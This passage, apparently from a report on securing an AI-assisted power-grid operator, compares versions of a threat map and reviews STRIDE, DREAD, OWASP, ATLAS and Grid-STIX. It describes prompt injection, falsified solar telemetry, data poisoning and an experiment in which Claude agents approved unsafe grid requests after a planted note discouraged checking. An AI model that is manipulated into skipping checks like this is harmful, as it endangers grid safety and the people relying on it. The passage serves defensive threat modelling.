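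The path from the manuals to the export limit stays marked on the map because the predicted voltage rise still depends on inverter settings from the manuals. The meters correct only the starting voltage. The risk is smaller, however, since Xia's smart-meter check stopped most of the unsafe requests that a wrong inverter setting had let past the digital twin.

The next table compares the four versions of Fernhill's map.

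| | Original | No command tool | Smart-meter check | Summary kept out of other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Marked paths | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Paths ending in an automatic command | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The smart-meter check removes only one mark, but that mark ranks highest, so the counts alone can be misleading. Fernhill could also make all three changes.

The meters add new entries because the metering company can now influence a check, as can anyone who edits the record of which phase each meter is on. If Fernhill also feeds the readings to the model, they become a sixth input and add up to three more paths.

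### What existing methods add

Fernhill can start with STRIDE, a method from Microsoft that sorts threats into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the components and the data flowing between them, marks the boundaries where trust changes and asks which of the six could happen at each point. Huang and colleagues used STRIDE to find 57 threats in five components of systems that use MCP.

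STRIDE covers threats that a list of documents would leave out, such as stolen login tokens, but its categories are a poor guide to defences. Huang and colleagues put prompt injection, training-data poisoning and altered data under tampering, although each needs a different defence. At Fernhill, STRIDE would probably produce one entry for false telemetry reaching the model and another for false telemetry reaching the twin. It does not require the analyst to check whether a single false reading can reach both.

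To rank their threats, Huang and colleagues used a companion method, DREAD, which adds up five ratings of up to 10 points each: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Adding them lets convenience outweigh harm. On their scale, a hidden and difficult attack that destroys a system might score

$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 0 = 20$$

which counts as medium. An easy attack that only discloses information could score

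$$5 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 10 = 41$$

which counts as critical. They gave the exposure of files containing access keys 10 points out of 50, with zero for damage. At Fernhill, such a key might open the command tool. This is why Fernhill's ranking puts physical consequence first and doesn't add anything up.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and a separate initiative covers agents. The edition that Huang and colleagues used includes prompt injection, excessive agency (more freedom to act than the job needs) and overreliance on the model's output, all of which apply at Fernhill. OWASP has since reordered the list, so a map should record risks by name, not number. MITRE, the US non-profit behind the widely used ATT&CK catalogue of computer attacks, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

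Both are good sources of test cases and of questions that an engineer might not think to ask. But a general list can't cover details specific to one installation, such as the fact that Fernhill's twin takes its line ratings from the same manuals as its model. A list may also include risks that nobody has measured. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 studies that had published code or data and found that most tested attacks through prompts, memory or tools, usually on a single agent. Attacks that unfold over a long period or exploit the people working with an agent received less attention.

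The 14 categories in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to Fernhill's inputs. They cover altered telemetry and a compromised channel for model updates, but not attacks during training. The paper also lists the records that would reveal each attack, such as the identity and source of every retrieved document. Keeping full copies of everything an agent reads can be expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests storing identifiers, labels and digital fingerprints that point to the originals. Fernhill could add a column to its map for the record that would show an attack on each path, with an empty cell where investigators would have no such record.

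*Grid-STIX* (Blakely and Karcz, 2025) extends a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, and is strongest on the physical side. It defines entries for equipment such as substations, solar units and smart meters, and for relationships such as which asset feeds, protects or controls another. It also covers suppliers and firmware versions. One example traces malicious firmware from the factory that makes a protection relay to the equipment the relay should protect. Fernhill could use the format to record that one company's server supplies the readings for hundreds of solar units. Grid-STIX has no entries for language models, prompts or retrieved passages, so Fernhill would have to add them, along with the link from telemetry to the twin.

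### Probabilities and missing connections

A map can't tell Fernhill how likely an attack is. The 95% in Xia's experiment applies to an attacker who already controls all the solar telemetry and knows the utility's network model. The chance that Fernhill will suffer such an attack in a given year is roughly

$$P(\text{someone gains control and tries}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{control})$$

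The result is about 1% if the first factor is 1 in 100, and about 0.01% if it is 1 in 10,000. Fernhill has no published data for choosing between these values, and the uncertainty about access is far larger than any in the experiment. Fernhill can still rank its paths, but it shouldn't turn the ranking into an expected number of incidents or a sum of money.

A map also leaves out any connection that nobody knew about. For example, the solar company and the metering company might rent servers from the same host. One intruder could then falsify both sets of readings, which would make the smart-meter check much less useful. An old script might also copy customers' emails into the alarm log's notes.

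To look for some of these connections, Fernhill could borrow the marker words from Pasquini and colleagues' defence, put a different one in each text input and search everything the model receives for them. For numbers, it could change one reading in a test copy of the system and see which outputs and checks respond. Neither method will find a connection that exists only occasionally, such as a backup server that takes over during storms. They also won't reveal who owns a supplier's servers, so Fernhill has to ask the supplier.

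The map covers each path separately, but an attacker can use two inputs at once. Five inputs form ten pairs, which with three outputs gives 30 combinations on top of the 15 single paths. Some combinations are more dangerous than the single paths they contain. Xia's Claude agents, for example, caused no violations under false telemetry alone but approved some unsafe requests when a note also discouraged checking. Fernhill probably can't test all 30 combinations, so it should start with those in which one input could persuade the model not to check the other.
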